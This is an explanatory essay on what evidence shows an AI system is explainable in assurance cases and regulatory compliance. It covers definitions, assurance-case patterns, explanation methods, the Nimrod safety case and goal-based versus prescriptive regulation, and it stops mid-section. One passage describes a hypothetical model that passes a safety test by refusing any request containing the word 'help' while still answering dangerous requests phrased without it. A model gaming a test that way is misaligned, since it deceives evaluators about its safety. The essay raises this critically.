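# What evidence shows that an AI system is explainable, in assurance cases and regulatory compliance

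## Explainability, assurance cases and compliance: the basic terms

An AI system is explainable to the degree that the people concerned can get a true and usable account of what it does and why. Regulators, auditors and customers increasingly ask developers to show that their systems are explainable. Some developers respond with an assurance case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated context. Others have to show that they comply with a law or a regulator's rule about explanation. In both cases, the developer must decide which test results, studies or documents would be sufficient evidence, usually with little guidance.

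Suppose a developer sells a model that helps hospital staff decide which patients to see first. The developer gives a reviewer feature-importance plots, which rank inputs such as age and heart rate by how much they moved the model's score. The developer also provides a model card, a short document describing what the model is for, how well it performs and where it falls short. The plots may not match what the model computes. Even if they do, a nurse may misread them or have no time to look. The model card is useful to an engineer but of almost no use to a patient who wants to know why the wait is so long. The plots and the model card are evidential artefacts, which are concrete items offered as evidence. The reviewer cannot judge either one without knowing which statement it is meant to support.

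### Explainability, interpretability and transparency

Explainability depends on the audience. ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025), a joint technical specification from two international standards bodies, defines explainability as a property that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour".

Interpretability, a narrower term than explainability, is the degree to which a person can understand how the model itself works. It supports explainability but does not guarantee it, since an engineer might follow every calculation in the triage model while the patient learns nothing. *Developing Trustworthy Assurance*, from the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, treats interpretability as one component of explainability. It uses "explainability" for the broader ability to communicate knowledge to whoever is asking, as when a clinician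 answers a patient's questions.

An AI system is transparent when its stakeholders receive appropriate information about it, such as its limitations, data sources and design goals.

Other writers use these words differently, sometimes with nearly opposite meanings. ISO/IEC acknowledge "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field. In *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework now under revision, the US standards agency NIST uses transparency for what happened, explainability for how the system reached a decision, and interpretability for why it did, including what the decision means to the user. Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, use interpretability as the umbrella term for both "transparent" models, which are simple enough to understand directly, and "explainable" ones, which people can understand only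 through later analysis. *Ergo, SMIRK is safe*, a safety case for a pedestrian emergency-braking component, follows a convention in which interpretability is a passive characteristic of a model and explainability an active one. Medicine alone has several competing definitions. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* describes one based on whether a person can reconstruct why a system made a prediction, another based on whether the system can justify the prediction, and a more technical one about how the system generates outputs.

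These differences affect what counts as proof. Under Ward and Habli's definition, a developer can make an opaque model more explainable by applying a suitable analysis tool to it. Under ISO/IEC's, the developer must also show that a particular audience understands the reasons. A developer facing a requirement should find out what its drafters meant by "explainable" before collecting evidence.

### Process-based and outcome-based explanations

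People also ask for explanations of different things. *What goes into an explanation?*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), distinguishes explanations of how an organisation built and ran a system from explanations of a particular result.

A process-based explanation describes how people designed, built and governed the system. For the triage model, it might record where the training data came from, who checked whether older patients were missing from it, and who approved the model for use.

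An outcome-based explanation describes why the system produced a particular result. The ICO's example is a fraud-detection model that outputs a distance between a customer and other customers, based on past transactions. That number means little to the customer, so an outcome-based explanation would put it in everyday language, for instance by naming the payments that looked unusual.

The feature-importance plots in the opening example are mainly evidence about outcomes, and the model card is mainly evidence about process, so neither can replace the other. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, insist that developers link technical explanation methods to explanations of the human decisions made during development. A plot may show that the triage model gives great weight to age, but not who decided that age was an acceptable input or why.

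### The parts of an assurance case

An assurance case sets out the reasoning that connects such artefacts to a conclusion. The Alan Turing Institute's *Components of an Assurance Case* explains the parts through an example about explainability.

The top level of an assurance case is a goal, a broad statement that the developer wants to establish, such as "Our system is explainable to users." No single document could prove this statement, because it doesn't specify who the users are, how they get their explanations, or whether anyone has checked that the explanations are valid.

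The developer therefore breaks the goal into claims, which are statements that need support from evidence or from further claims. One claim in the example is that the interface provides simple uncertainty estimates alongside the system's outputs.

The argument is the reasoning that connects these levels. Developers have to explain why uncertainty estimates would help make the system explainable, and why this set of claims is enough together. They often draw the whole structure as a diagram of boxes and arrows, most commonly in Goal Structuring Notation. Some start from an argument pattern, which is a reusable template of the claims that a goal needs.

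The context specifies the audience, time, setting and purpose of the explanation. In the institute's example, the same goal could apply to healthcare professionals triaging patients in a hospital or to patients using a smartphone app remotely. The goal is worded the same in both contexts, but the developer would need different claims and evidence to support it in each.

Evidence comes at the bottom. For the claim about uncertainty estimates, the institute suggests design documentation and results from workshops in which users judged whether the estimates made sense to them. This is a teaching example, so there are no workshop results to assess, but it shows where each piece of evidence would fit.

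Reviewers then have to judge evidential weight, which is how much a piece of evidence should change their belief in a claim. They also look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim or to doubt that the evidence supports it. If all the workshop participants had worked for the developer, that would be a defeater. The estimates might still be clear to nurses, but the workshops would no longer give much reason to think so.

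### Where the method came from

Assurance cases grew out of safety cases, which argue that a system is safe enough to operate in a given setting. In energy, petrochemicals and transport, assurance traditionally meant following specific rules of product design. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to question that approach, because it did not encourage developers to assess the safety of their own systems comprehensively. Britain's offshore industry is a well-known example. Its 1992 safety case regulations put into effect some of the main recommendations of the Cullen Report on the 1988 Piper Alpha oil platform disaster, according to *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) by the Health and Safety Executive, the country's workplace safety regulator.

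Buhl and colleagues also describe the working assumption in safety cases that a system is unsafe unless someone argues convincingly otherwise. If the same burden of proof applies to explainability, the developer has to show that the triage model is not opaque, and a reviewer does not have to prove that it is.

### Checklists and conformity assessment

A checklist records whether the developer has done certain things, while an assurance case must also include an argument for why doing them was enough. According to Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, this explicit argument distinguishes assurance cases from guidelines and standards, which essentially specify only the evidence that a developer must produce.

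The people who write a checklist have reasons for its items, but the checklist doesn't state them. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, point out that an auditor can check every document a safety standard requires and still find no stated argument that those documents demonstrate safety. This becomes a problem when the drafters' assumptions no longer hold. The paper's example is the assumption that safety functions are fairly simple, which is false for a robot that must respond to complex surroundings. An explainability checklist has the same weakness. If one item is whether the system provides feature-importance scores, the triage developer can truthfully tick the box without anyone checking whether the scores are right or whether nurses can use them.

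Buhl and colleagues report criticism that safety cases can create a false sense of assurance. They find little empirical evidence that the method works, although most practitioners consider it effective. Traditional assurance cases also assume that the system and the body of evidence are fairly stable and that humans manage the change process. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) argues that autonomous AI systems strain all three assumptions. For example, a developer who updates the triage model every month cannot assume that last year's user study still applies.

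Conformity assessment is the legal procedure by which a manufacturer or an outside body shows that a product meets legal requirements before anyone sells or uses it. European machinery law, as Adler and Klaes describe it, sets essential health and safety requirements, and manufacturers can use officially recognised standards to help demonstrate compliance. The legislator decides what the manufacturer must show, and the result determines whether the product may enter the market. An assurance case can have as its goal any property that matters for the system. It has no legal effect of its own, but a regulator may accept it as a means of compliance, that is, a method of showing that a developer has met one of the regulator's requirements.

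### Methods that produce explanations

An explanation method produces an account of a model's behaviour. Global methods describe how the model works overall, and local methods describe a single prediction. Post-hoc methods analyse a model after training. For any of these methods, a reviewer will want to know the explanation's fidelity, which is how closely it matches what the model actually does. Fidelity can depend on the operating inputs, the range of inputs that the system meets in real use. For example, a method that tracks a model well on the developer's test data may do worse on a hospital's actual patients.

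People can understand some models, such as short decision trees and points-based scores, by reading them directly. The model is its own explanation, so the explanation cannot misrepresent it. A tree with thousands of branches can still be inspected, but it is too large to understand.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) approximates a complicated model near one input. It generates many altered versions of that input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple model to the results, giving most weight to the versions closest to the original. The simple model serves as the explanation, and it applies only near that input.

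SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) is a feature-attribution method, meaning it assigns each input a share of the prediction. It writes the prediction as f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φₙ, where φ₀ is the model's average prediction and φᵢ is the contribution of input i, averaged over every possible order of adding the inputs. The number of combinations grows so fast with the number of inputs that the software has to estimate these values for most models.

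Saliency maps are most common for images. The method scores each pixel by how strongly the model's output responds to it and displays the scores as a heat map, so a radiologist can see which part of a scan most influenced the output. The map does not show what the model detected there.

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the result. For example, a loan applicant might be told that they would have got the loan if their income had been £3,000 higher. This kind of explanation suits people who want to contest a decision or do better next time. One decision usually has many possible counterfactuals, so someone has to choose which to present.

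Language models can also write out reasoning in ordinary prose before or alongside an answer. It reads like a person's working, but a reader cannot tell from the text alone whether it reflects what produced the answer. The March 2025 draft of TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of explanation. A rationale identifies causes that did affect the decision, while a justification gives sufficient grounds for choosing that decision without assuming anything about what affected it. A model's written reasoning could therefore count as an explanation under the draft and still reveal nothing about how the model reached its answer.

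### Explainability as a claim, explanations as evidence

Developers and reviewers often confuse evidence that a system is explainable with explanations used as evidence of something else, such as safety.

If the goal is to show that the triage system is explainable, the developer needs evidence about the explanations themselves, such as a test of their fidelity or a study of how nurses use them. Supplying more plots does not provide this evidence.

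If the goal is safety, explanations can be part of the evidence. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) sets out a framework for using them this way in Britain's health service. During validation, developers use local explanations to check whether predictions align with expected clinical reasoning, and after deployment they monitor whether the explanations drift. These explanations are largely for the safety team. An attribution method could help that team find a dangerous fault even if no nurse or patient ever saw its output.

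The same finding can therefore be good evidence that a system is explainable and a reason to doubt that it is safe. For example, accurate and readable explanations might show that the triage model relies heavily on which ambulance service brought the patient in. NIST similarly notes that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate or fair.

Both uses depend on fidelity, since an inaccurate explanation misleads both the nurse and the safety engineer. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) noted that a precise and correct explanation could give a certification authority confidence in a system, but that concrete methods for producing evidence of an explanation's correctness were still lacking. A safety case that relies on explanations therefore needs a supporting claim that those explanations are accurate, with its own evidence.

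## How an assurance case divides explainability into claims

The goal "the triage model is explainable" is too vague to check. *Ethical Assurance* (Burr and Leslie, 2021) recommends naming the system, the context and the aim in the goal.

For the triage model, a better goal might be that nurses at the front desk can understand the model's scores. To support that goal, the developer could claim that a nurse sees which measurements most affected a patient's score before deciding who goes first. This claim would be false if the display listed the wrong measurements or loaded after the nurse had decided. For each of these possible failures, the developer can add a claim that it doesn't happen and look for evidence to support it.

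Developers can use argument patterns instead of working all this out from scratch. Two published patterns, one from the University of York and one from the Alan Turing Institute, divide explainability quite differently.

### Ward and Habli's pattern

Ward and Habli, researchers at York, wrote their assurance case pattern for safety-critical systems. Its top claim is "The {ML model} is sufficiently {interpretable} in the intended {context}," and the developer replaces the words in braces. The model can be a single component or the whole system. Ward and Habli use "interpretable" as an umbrella term, so the developer must replace it with a particular type of interpretability, such as explanations of individual decisions.

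Before filling in the assurance case, the developer has to ask why the project needs interpretability. An accident investigator wants to reconstruct one decision, while an engineer choosing between designs wants to understand the whole model. A single product may therefore need several versions of the top claim.

Three claims support the top one: the developer has used the right method, in the right context and in the right format.

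The claim about method is that the method provides the type of interpretability the top claim promises, with enough fidelity for the context. A global summary of the model, for example, would not support a claim about individual accidents. Ward and Habli warn that even high-fidelity explanations can mislead people. Such explanations may not capture causes, several very different ones may fit the same model equally well, and a small change in the input can alter them greatly. A single fidelity score does not address any of these defeaters.

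The claim about context splits into time, setting and audience. A diagnostic tool may need to explain each prediction immediately, whereas a self-driving car may only need to explain its decisions after an incident. Explanations that engineers can generate in the office are no use to a doctor who cannot open them in the clinic. The claim about format is that the audience can understand the explanation in the form they receive. A ranked list of forty inputs could be accurate and arrive on time but still be too hard for a busy nurse to understand.

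A lot depends on the word "sufficiently", but the pattern sets no threshold for it. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, reviewed 112 studies, including Ward and Habli's, and found that safety cases often underspecify their acceptability criteria.

### The retinal-disease example

Ward and Habli try out the pattern on a system for diagnosing retinal disease from eye scans, which the AI company DeepMind described in 2018. The system has two neural networks. The first turns a scan into a segmentation map, which marks out the different tissues. The second uses the map to produce a diagnosis and a referral, with confidence levels. Clinicians can inspect the map.

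The filled-in top claim is roughly that the logic of the two-network system is sufficiently transparent to retinal clinicians, in the diagnosis pathway, alongside each prediction. The clinicians are supposed to understand the sequence from scan to map to diagnosis, but nobody interprets either network.

The diagram of the finished argument includes only two artefacts as evidence: the segmentation map, and the system's structure together with the map. The rest of the support comes from explanatory statements. The table below lists the support for each claim and some evidence that could fill the gaps.

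| Claim | Support in the example | Basis | Evidence that could fill the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right type of method | The system makes a map and then a diagnosis, much as clinicians do | Design fact, plus an asserted resemblance | Observation of how clinicians actually reach a diagnosis |
| Adequate fidelity | The system's logic is its own explanation | Definition | Tests of the map against expert labels, and of how edits to the map change the diagnosis |
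| Right time | The map comes with the diagnosis, and clinicians need an explanation every time | Design fact, plus a statement of need | Clinic logs showing when the map appears and when the clinician decides |
| Right setting | Clinicians clearly need access in the clinic | Statement of need | A check of the clinic's screens, and records of who opens the map |
| Right audience | Clinicians need an explanation to understand and trust the predictions | Statement of need | A study of who acts on the output and what they need to know |
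| Right format | Clinicians already understand this kind of process | Assertion | A user study that includes some faulty maps |

None of the six claims rests on a measurement. The clearest example is the claim about setting, that explanations are available in the clinic. Ward and Habli support it by observing that clinicians need explanations there, which is a good reason to require access but doesn't show that the clinic provides it.

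Ward and Habli argue that the fidelity claim holds by definition for an account of the system's logic, because the logic is the account. This is true of the bare sequence of steps, and knowing that sequence is useful. If the second network receives only the map, its diagnosis cannot depend on anything in the scan that the map leaves out. A clinician can also compare the map with the scan and notice, say, fluid that the first network missed. But if the second network makes a wrong diagnosis because it has learned to react to an irrelevant quirk at the edge of the map, the clinician would see an accurate map next to a wrong diagnosis, with nothing to explain how one led to the other.

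The claim about format depends on the assumption that clinicians will understand a system whose steps look like their own. Burr and Leslie call this kind of link between evidence and claim a warrant, a term they take from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, and they want developers to state it openly. This warrant looks weak, because people can recognise a familiar series of steps and still be wrong about how the software carries them out. A developer could test it by giving clinicians altered maps and asking them to predict the system's diagnosis.

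The example is only an illustration in a workshop paper, and Ward and Habli say that the claims need appropriate evidence and that practitioners should try the pattern and suggest improvements. Still, a developer could follow the pattern and produce an argument with no measurements in it. Lee and colleagues list Ward and Habli's paper as one of only six that explicitly use mechanistic evidence, which explains a model's behaviour by analysing its workings. The retinal example fits that description loosely at best, because it does not analyse the inner workings of either network.

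### The Alan Turing Institute's pattern

The institute's report *Trustworthy Digital Mental Healthcare* contains a pattern for technologies such as wellness apps and tools that support clinicians' decisions. The institute developed the pattern after a series of workshops in 2022. Participants disliked having to rely on privacy policies with little information about how companies used their data, and one said, "It is not consent because you are not informed."

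The pattern's goal is that the people a system affects can get appropriate explanations of it. Below the goal, one branch covers process-based explanations and the other outcome-based explanations, and each branch contains two arguments.

On the process side, the argument over transparency and accountability is that outsiders should be able to find out who is accountable within the organisation, why the team made its choices about data, who funded the work and whether anyone had a conflict of interest. The institute included the claim about funding because workshop participants with experience of these technologies cared about it. A reviewer can easily check whether a funding statement exists, but would have to ask users whether they find the explanation of the data choices "meaningful".

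The argument over responsible governance is the longest and has three parts:

- Engagement: affected people can make sense of how the system uses their data, and they accept the way the team has defined the problem.
- Interpretability: the model is accurate enough compared with the alternatives without compromising interpretability, and the explanation methods are consistent and represent the underlying model well enough.
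- Accessible communication: the team can convey uncertainty appropriately to the people concerned, within whatever time they have.

On the outcome side, the argument about informed and autonomous decisions includes claims that the system's rationale is detailed enough for a person to contest it and to give informed consent. It also includes the claim that the system presents its result in a way that is unlikely to undermine the person's own judgement.

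The argument over sustained impact covers explanations of the system's safety, effectiveness and longer-term effects. The report gives the example of a chatbot that keeps repeating an inaccurate explanation and loses its users' trust, a problem that a user test on launch day would not reveal.

The fidelity claim, that explanation methods represent the model, is on the process side, under governance. On the outcome side, the rationale only has to be "sufficiently expressive". An app could therefore give a clear, detailed but false reason for recommending a course of therapy and still satisfy the claims about consent and contestability as worded. A developer using the pattern should make those claims depend on the fidelity claim.

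The institute deliberately does not specify what evidence should support any of these claims, partly because it thinks the right evidence depends on the context. It also tells developers not to use the pattern as a checklist and expects them to complete it with the people affected.

### Safety or autonomy

Ward and Habli's pattern ties explainability to safety. A developer applying it to the triage model would probably focus on a hazard, such as a nurse following a badly wrong score. The explanation would then have to help the nurse notice the error. The Turing Institute's pattern ties explainability to autonomy and the ability to challenge a result. With this pattern, the developer would focus on the patient in the waiting room, who wants to know why other people have gone first and what to do if the reason is wrong.

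Burr and Leslie, both then at the Turing Institute, criticised the safety framing a year before the institute's own pattern appeared. They accept that it ties interpretability to clearly stated outcomes, but object that it also separates interpretability from wider concerns such as informed consent and respect for autonomy. As evidence, they quote safety guidance that treats interpretability as a "soft constraint", which developers must link to a safety outcome if they want to make it a safety requirement. As an analogy, they describe a power station that runs safely and reliably while polluting its surroundings.

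They also concede that the pattern could serve other goals, since Ward and Habli tell developers to begin by asking why a project needs interpretability. Ward and Habli themselves list informed consent and protection against unfair models among the reasons for wanting interpretability, and they mention contestability as a use for explanations when a model performs poorly. The pattern also allows a developer to name patients as the audience.

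So the criticism is right about the paper's emphasis but only partly right about its structure. The structure has no claim about what people can do once they have the explanation. A patient might receive an accurate account of the triage score, on time and in plain English, and still have nobody to complain to. The Turing Institute's pattern includes a claim that people have a way to contest results and get redress, and another that auditors can scrutinise the system's continuing behaviour.

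One practical advantage of the safety framing is that reviewers can measure "sufficiently" against a hazard, for example by comparing how often nurses follow bad scores with and without the explanation. They have no comparably clear measure of whether a rationale is expressive enough for informed consent.

Even on safety, however, Ward and Habli's pattern includes a claim that clinicians can understand the explanation, but not that they make better decisions as a result. A segmentation map might help a clinician catch errors, or it might make the system look so sensible that the clinician stops checking. The wider safety case would have to establish which happens.

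The Turing Institute's explainability pattern doesn't address whether users have a choice about using the system. Because the waiting list for counselling was two years long, one workshop participant had used online therapy despite disliking it. A perfect explanation would not have given that person an alternative. The institute puts the claim that non-digital services remain a viable option in a separate pattern for fairness. A developer who uses only the explainability pattern could therefore show that users understood the app but miss that they had no alternative to it.

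### Use and revision since 2022

No developer seems to have published a case in 2025 or 2026 that fills in either pattern for a deployed system, and neither pattern has a finished revision. Habli's more recent work is mostly about safety as a whole, and *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) takes a whole-system approach.

*A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill, Habli and colleagues, 2025) examines software used in British hospitals. The paper focuses on safe deployment, but the software is a good test of the interpretability pattern. When it classifies a biopsy slide as suspicious, it shows pathologists the single most suspicious spot and a tissue map that obscures everything else. When it finds nothing suspicious, it provides only the classification.

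This software would not satisfy Ward and Habli's claim about time if pathologists need an explanation with every prediction, as the retinal clinicians supposedly did, because it provides none for negative results. A missed cancer is a negative result, so the pathologist would get no map in the case where the software's error could do the most harm. A useful explanation of "nothing found" may not be possible, but a developer using the pattern would at least have to address the problem.

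In 2024, Turing Institute researchers drafted a new version for digital twins in healthcare, which are computer models of a patient or organ that draw on real data. The TEA-DT project's *Explainability Argument Pattern* has the narrower goal of showing that a trained professional can explain the twin's outputs to patients. It replaces the earlier branches with five strategies, which address how professionals communicate, what patients understand, how users are trained, what the explanations cover, and transparency.

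Several of the new claims are much easier to refute. One is that the outputs are explainable to patients with different levels of education, which a developer could test by comparing how well each group understands them. The draft also includes a claim that there is a mechanism for assessing patients' understanding after they get an explanation. That claim would be true even if every patient failed the assessment, so the developer also needs a claim about the results.

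About 45 researchers and developers helped create this draft and two others, according to *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform*, the TEA Platform's introduction to the institute's assurance-case software. The draft's instructions tell reviewers to assume that many relevant claims are missing, and invite them to flag any they would not know how to support. By January 2026, users of the software could share cases and patterns, but the TEA Platform's *About the Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform* still listed plugins for pattern templates as "coming soon". Limited demand may be part of the problem, since people working on digital twins reported in the Alan Turing Institute's *Analysis of Survey Results* that they mainly sought assurance about technical and economic performance and gave less attention to ethical and legal properties.

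Both patterns leave the developer to connect claims to evidence, a step other researchers have studied. *DEMM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that builds on the assurance-case tradition, scores whether the records of an individual decision are sufficient to answer a question about the decision's governance. It measures overclaiming as it degrades the evidence in a controlled way. A similar test could remove the segmentation map from the retinal example and check which of the six claims a developer would still make.

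*Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* names the evidence to provide at five checkpoints, from identifying hazards to monitoring after release. For example, a developer would put feature-importance plots in the hazard log and provide a review of whether clinicians can use the explanations. The framework is a single author's proposal, and its worked example is a simulated sepsis warning system. The framework checks explanations against clinical reasoning, so a plausible explanation could pass even if it misrepresented the model.

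## Why the required evidence is left open

The Alan Turing Institute gives two reasons for not naming any evidential artefacts in its explainability and fairness patterns. The first is that prescribing evidence is "too difficult outside of highly constrained contexts", where the system's use, AI technique and audience are already known. The second is that developers and regulators should be free to decide what evidence is appropriate as best practice develops, since many of the standards they would need did not exist when the institute was writing.

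Both are good reasons to leave a fixed list of documents out of a general template, but they do little to justify a regulator not saying what would count as proof.

### Evidence depends on the use, the technique and the audience

The institute is reluctant to set a template that requires the same artefacts from everyone, because some developers would have to do useless work. With the triage model, for example, a reviewer learns almost nothing about patients from a study with nurses, and the fidelity test that SHAP plots need would be pointless for a points-based score that nurses can add up themselves.

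A developer who uses the pattern removes much of this difficulty by filling in the system, its context of use and its stakeholders, which are the details the institute says are missing. A regulator writing rules only for hospital triage software would also know most of these details. Even a general rule could require developers to test explanations on the kind of people who will receive them.

There may be a deeper obstacle to naming tests. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Benchmarks* that regulators can rely on a fixed test only when a causal theory links the test to later performance. A car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h should also protect them at 30 km/h, because slower crashes involve smaller forces. Deep learning has no comparable theory. Their example is a talking toy that must refuse dangerous requests. If every dangerous request in the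 official test contained the word "help", a model could pass by refusing anything with that word, yet still answer a dangerous request without it.

This is a good argument against treating any single test as conclusive, but it applies just as much to a test chosen by the developer, who could have chosen one the model was likely to pass. Evidence about the audience is stronger. If a random sample of a hospital's nurses understand the explanations, that is some statistical reason to think their colleagues will too, at least until the model or the display changes.

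### Who should be free to choose

The institute argues for freedom to choose evidence partly because standards are lacking. This reason for waiting to prescribe evidence weakens as standards bodies publish drafts. The institute also treats developers and regulators alike, although their interests differ. A developer gains if the assurance case succeeds, so it has a motive to choose favorable evidence. A regulator could use the same freedom to demand a particular test.

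Instead of prescribing evidence, the institute offers three questions: whether the evidence is relevant to the claim, whether it is sufficient to justify the claim, and whether the whole case has enough probative value to justify the goal. These are sensible questions, but a developer can answer yes to all of them without saying what evidence would fail. The institute also suggests aids such as model cards, warning labels for data hazards and a method for assuring the safety of machine learning, but none of these tests whether anyone understands an explanation.

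### Goal-based and prescriptive regulation

Safety regulators had a similar disagreement decades earlier. In goal-based regulation, the regulator sets an outcome and companies decide how to achieve it. In prescriptive regulation, the regulator specifies the means. In an example from *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation* (Penny, Eaton and colleagues, 2001), the goal-based rule is "People shall be prevented from falling over the edge of the cliff", while the prescriptive rule requires a rail one metre high. For the triage model, a goal-based rule might require that nurses can tell why a patient got a high score, while a prescriptive rule might require a feature-importance plot beside every score.

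Penny and colleagues, who worked for Britain's civil aviation regulator and the consultancy Adelard, describe three problems with prescription:

- A company that carries out every required action has met its legal duty, so if there is an accident anyway, people blame the rules and the regulator.
- The rules distil past experience, so they can suit new designs badly or even create dangers.
- The rules record best practice on the day someone wrote them, and may eventually stop companies from adopting anything better.

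The last problem is serious for explainability because methods change quickly. A regulator that required LIME when it appeared in 2016 would have done so a year before SHAP came out, and neither method was designed to check a language model's written reasoning.

The ICO's *Annexe 5*, part of its guidance on explaining AI decisions, applies the goal-based argument to AI. It contrasts assurance cases with an older approach in which "one-size-fits-all" standards specified how to build systems, and governance was often a check-box exercise after the system was built. A developer using an assurance case would instead begin the assurance work at the start of the project and set goals based on the risks of that application.

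The ICO also expects practical benefits. A hospital could ask to see the assurance case before buying the triage model. The developer could give patients a plain summary and auditors the full version, and restrict commercially sensitive evidence to certain reviewers.

These benefits are plausible, but the ICO gives no examples of organisations that achieved them. It also expects uniform procedures to make the documentation easier to standardise and automate, which could bring back the form-filling it wants to avoid. The annexe doesn't give the Turing Institute independent support, because the ICO and the institute designed the guidance together. The ICO is now reviewing the guidance following the Data (Use and Access) Act.

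Prescriptive rules also have a better record than the ICO's description suggests. Rushby cites British steam boilers, which exploded 561 times between 1866 and 1875 but 317 times between 1886 and 1895. Deaths fell from 636 to 185, even though boiler pressures had risen sharply. An 1899 assessment attributed the improvement to better design, operation and technology, so the rules don't account for all of it. Still, Rushby considers prescriptive rules effective when people apply them diligently, as with building codes.

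It is hard to know which artefacts a prescriptive rule about explanations should name, because the people who write such rules have no record of failures like the hundreds of explosions that boiler engineers learned from. A nurse who misreads a plot explaining a model's output, for example, may never find out.

### The Nimrod safety case

The history of safety cases suggests that goal-based regulation often fails in its aim of preventing box-ticking. On 2 September 2006, a British military Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. An independent review led by Charles Haddon-Cave, published in 2009, examined the aircraft's safety case. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) quotes the review as calling the case "essentially a 'paperwork' exercise" and concluding that proper skill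 and care in preparing it would have saved the aircraft.

*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes what went wrong with the Nimrod safety case. The manufacturer took four years to write it and charged several hundred thousand pounds. The crews and engineers who worked with the aircraft were not involved, and very few knew that the case existed. It was signed off during a PowerPoint session, when 40% of the risks were still open or poorly mitigated, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. Many of those involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

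Haddon-Cave found similar faults in other military safety cases. Contractors wrote them only for compliance and tended to give the answer the customer wanted, and auditors checked the process rather than the substance. The ICO associates much the same habits with prescriptive governance, but the whole assurance case can also become a box-ticking exercise when the evidence is left open. An explainability case could fail in the same way if consultants filled it with plots and diagrams and never asked a nurse to read one.

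Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. He recommended keeping them, but wanted the armed forces to write them in-house with help from front-line staff and to rename them "Risk Cases", so that nobody would start by assuming safety.

### Confirmation bias

Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues in *Cost-Effective Certification of Software-Intensive Systems* that regulators should stop basing certification on arguments for safety. She objects that "There is always a way to argue that something is safe", even when it isn't. Because of confirmation bias, people who set out to prove that a system is safe will concentrate on the evidence that it is, and interpret what they find accordingly.

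Haddon-Cave's investigation of the Nimrod lists the safety case as one of seven factors, alongside poor design dating from the 1960s and a history of fuel leaks that nobody took seriously enough. Leveson therefore overstates its findings in claiming that it placed primary responsibility on the use of safety cases. But the worry about bias doesn't depend on the Nimrod. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research showing that a safety case without confirmation bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, call confirmation bias a credible criticism of the method, although they work at York, where much of it originated.

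A developer has many opportunities to select evidence for an explainability case. Different explanation methods can rank the inputs to the same triage score differently, and the developer could present only the ranking that looks most like clinical judgement. The developer could also run three user studies and report only the one in which the nurses did best. Either choice would mislead the reviewer, even though every document in the case would be accurate.

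Defenders of safety cases reply that prescriptive regimes are no better. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* points out that it is just as hard to prove that following a set of rules makes something safe. Ladkin (2014) asked on a system-safety mailing list why, if confirmation bias is such a big problem, the people who approve civil aircraft don't suffer badly from it. These are fair points about how reviewers judge evidence, but they don't address how developers select it. A developer who must run one specified test and report the result has much less choice over what evidence to present.

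Accident statistics don't settle the argument. Leveson claimed in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson, who used to regulate that industry in Britain, could find no source for this and says the North Sea figures don't support it. He cites a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that safety case regulations improved how companies identify and control hazards. Hopkins reports in *Explaining "Safety Case"* that the US commission on the 2010 Gulf of Mexico blowout criticised the prescriptive regime there and recommended a performance-based approach tailored to each facility.

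There is also little direct research. Habli and colleagues point out that the main study of safety cases' effectiveness relies on published literature and interviews. Rae and McDermid (2012), in *Goal-Based Safety Standards*, looked for empirical grounds for preferring goal-based or prescriptive regulation and reached no definitive conclusion. So a regulator choosing between them for explainability has to rely mostly on reasoning about incentives.

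### Comparison, guidance and ambiguity

Leaving the required evidence open also makes assurance cases hard to compare. Suppose one triage developer submits a study of twelve nurses and another submits a fidelity score. A hospital choosing between them cannot tell which product is more explainable, because the two results measure different things. Penny and colleagues recognised this problem when companies started bringing regulators evidence prepared under many different standards. They said the regulator must ensure "parity of assurance" whichever standard a company uses.

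Developers may also not know how to build a convincing case. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists lack of guidance on constructing arguments as one of four common criticisms. Penny and colleagues report that some British defence contractors still struggled after several years under goal-based standards. Safety experts were scarce, so contractors might have to hire outsiders who didn't know the product. Some had designed the system before thinking about the argument, then found that nobody had collected the necessary data.

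Small firms probably suffer most, because they are least likely to employ such experts. Examples would help them, but companies often keep their assurance cases confidential, and Habli and colleagues find very little reported reuse of argument patterns between organisations.

*The Explainability Trilemma*, a 2026 article in a newsletter on AI assurance, accepts that regulators have good reasons not to prescribe explanation methods, but argues that without a shared way of documenting choices and trade-offs, "flexibility becomes ambiguity". For example, a cautious developer might pay for a large user study while a competitor submits a model card, and neither would know whether the regulator wanted more.

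### Review, defeaters and criteria agreed in advance

Wilkinson's main answer to confirmation bias is a strong regulator. He says the British and Australian offshore regimes depend on officials who rigorously challenge each safety case, and that these officials seem to have had higher status and pay than their American counterparts.

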